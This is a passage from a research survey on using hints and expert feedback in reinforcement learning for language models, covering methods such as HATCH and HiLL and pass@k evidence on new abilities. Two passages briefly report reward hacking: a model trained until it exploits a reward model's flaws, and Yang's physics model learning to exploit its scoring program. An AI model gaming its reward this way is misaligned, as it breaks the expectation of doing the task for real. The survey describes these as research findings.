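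The ASH method trains language models on hinted and unhinted versions of each problem and learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity to imitate the general effect of a hint. Models using the vector beat ordinary GRPO by 3.8 to 5.9 points on competition mathematics, compared with at most two points without it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the vector, which acts as a kind of general-purpose hint and stays in use after training.

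Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Teach to Learn*, tested withdrawal more directly. In their method, HATCH, the model reads the reference solution to a problem it has failed and writes four hints for itself. It then makes eight attempts with each. GRPO multiplies the advantages from these attempts by a weight:

weight = κ × [F / (F + M)]^γ

F is the share of problems on which every attempt without a hint fails, and M is the share on which some of these attempts succeed and some fail. The constant κ (kappa) sets the strength of the weight, γ (gamma) sets how sharply it falls, and the weight is kept between 0 and 1. With γ at 5, the best setting, and κ at 1, the weight is 0.59 when F is nine times as large as M, and only 0.03 when the two are equal. Hints therefore count heavily while the model has little else to learn from, and their influence fades quickly as it starts to succeed without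 them.

These are the average scores of Qwen3-8B on nine benchmarks, again without hints:

| Use of hints in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No hints (GRPO) | 47.6% |
| Constant weight | 45.0% |
| Weight falls steadily | 48.3% |
| Weight falls exponentially, in stages | 51.3% |
| Weight depends on the model's progress | 53.8% |

With a constant weight, the hints hurt more than they helped. The updates from hinted and unhinted attempts were often nearly unrelated, so the model could keep improving at using hints without improving at solving problems. Wang and colleagues also reran QuestA with its hints gradually reduced, and it beat GRPO by 0.6 to 1.5 points on three models. This result is closer to the modest gain in QuestA's own comparison than to the losses Le's group found.

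POPE works without gradually removing hints, but half of its practice has no hints from the start. HATCH with a constant weight can produce 32 attempts with hints for every eight without, and those eight have all failed. The balance between practice with and without hints may therefore matter more than whether hints eventually disappear.

Withdrawing hints on a fixed timetable is risky. In *ADHint* (2025), a model trained this way became increasingly random late in training and its performance collapsed. As with a human instructor, it is safer to reduce help when the learner's results justify it. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives hints only when a whole batch fails. Hints are also used beyond small experimental models. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes partial solutions that get shorter as the model improves.

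### Experts who respond to the model's attempts

A written hint, like a live instruction, puts the agent in a state it would seldom reach by itself, and the reward then depends on what the agent does from there. But the expert usually writes the solution before training begins and never sees how the model uses it. This saves the expert a lot of time, since one solution can be used in thousands of attempts, but the hint may explain a step the model can already do and leave out the one it keeps getting wrong.

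*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces HiLL, a method in which a second model writes the hints. This model reads the problem, the reference solution and one of the learner's failed attempts. It earns more reward for hints whose lessons are likely to carry over to the problem without the hint. In Wang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, HiLL averaged 49.4 per cent and QuestA 49.1, so responding to the learner's mistakes added little. Le's group found that HiLL led by 2.5 to 3.7 points, but they compared it with their own version of QuestA.

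In *K2-Horizon* (2026), an advisor program comments while a model works on software, science and other tasks. The advisor can see hidden information, such as the tests the solution must pass, and uses it to find the weak point in the current attempt, but it may support its advice only with evidence the model can also see. The developers ran the model on 168,990 tasks and repeated every failed one with the advisor to collect successful examples for training.

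*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a method closer to human instruction. It is designed for tasks such as creative writing, where no program can check the result and human experts have time to judge only a few samples. The experts write comments on the model's recent outputs, which are used to improve a reward model. Training continues until the model starts to exploit the reward model's flaws, and then the experts comment on new outputs. For creative writing with Qwen3-8B, the best version of the method recovered 80 per cent of the performance with up to 20 times fewer expert samples. However, the feedback changes the reward between rounds of training and does not guide the model during an attempt.

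A model can also learn to make better use of a teacher. Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained models in simulated lessons to ask for corrections and apply them. Practice on mathematics improved their use of feedback in programming, and vice versa. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) rewards a model for correcting its wrong answers after a teacher's comments. Like the agents that Watkins and colleagues trained to follow advice, these models get better at using a teacher's help, which is a different aim from learning to work without a teacher.

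### New abilities or better reliability

A higher score can mean that the model solves problems it could never solve before, or that it makes fewer mistakes on those it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If the success rate on a problem is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose that training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) from 1 to 30 per cent. The model has become more reliable but hasn't gained a new ability, because before training it already had a 92 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

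*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure and found that untrained models could already produce the correct answers, given 128 or 1,024 attempts. With many attempts, they solved more problems than the models trained from them. Later work has found exceptions. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning made some problems solvable that the original model had failed in 256 attempts, but over time the model became unable to solve a growing number of others. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) likewise reports that learning hard problems can expand the range of problems a model solves while making it forget easy ones.

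Whether reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve also depends on the task and the model. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a clear expansion on artificial logic puzzles, which the models had probably seen less of in earlier training. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version as the number of attempts per problem (k) grew, but the 32-billion-parameter base model did not.

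Hints should be most likely to create new abilities on problems where ordinary training finds no reward. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) tested this on 595 problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts. After training with hints, the model solved 10.0 per cent of them within 16 unhinted attempts, compared with 7.0 per cent after ordinary GRPO, averaged over three runs. The advantage is real but small, and it was measured on problems the model trained on. QuestA reduced the number of AIME 2024 problems that its model failed in all 32 attempts from five to two. This is weaker evidence, because a model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 32 about half the time.

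In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models with the ones they were trained from. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model had got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the problems that only the original model solved, newly solved problems accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, five held up when Yang checked them further.

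QuestA and KnowRL, both trained with hints, gained at most 1.8 points in this way, but they led the 20 models on the harder physics set. Of their 19 clearest wins there, 13 held up when checked. However, KnowRL used QuestA's training problems, so the choice of problems may explain their lead just as well as the hints.

Yang also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. The model seemed not to know how to set up each problem before starting the algebra, so Yang supplied that knowledge. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its score on 87 new problems from 0.16 to 0.26. Adding the set-up as a hint changed the score by only another 0.01, with a margin of error that includes zero, and training on a teacher's full derivations lowered it by 0.05. When the reward itself depended on the set-up, the model learned to exploit the scoring program. Each of these versions had only one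 run of at most 60 updates, so a longer run might have done better.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may gain more. Qu and colleagues expect hints to be insufficient when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires, because it then can't build on the steps it is given. They suggest that such a model may have to learn directly from the expert's solution, although this did more harm than good in their own experiment.
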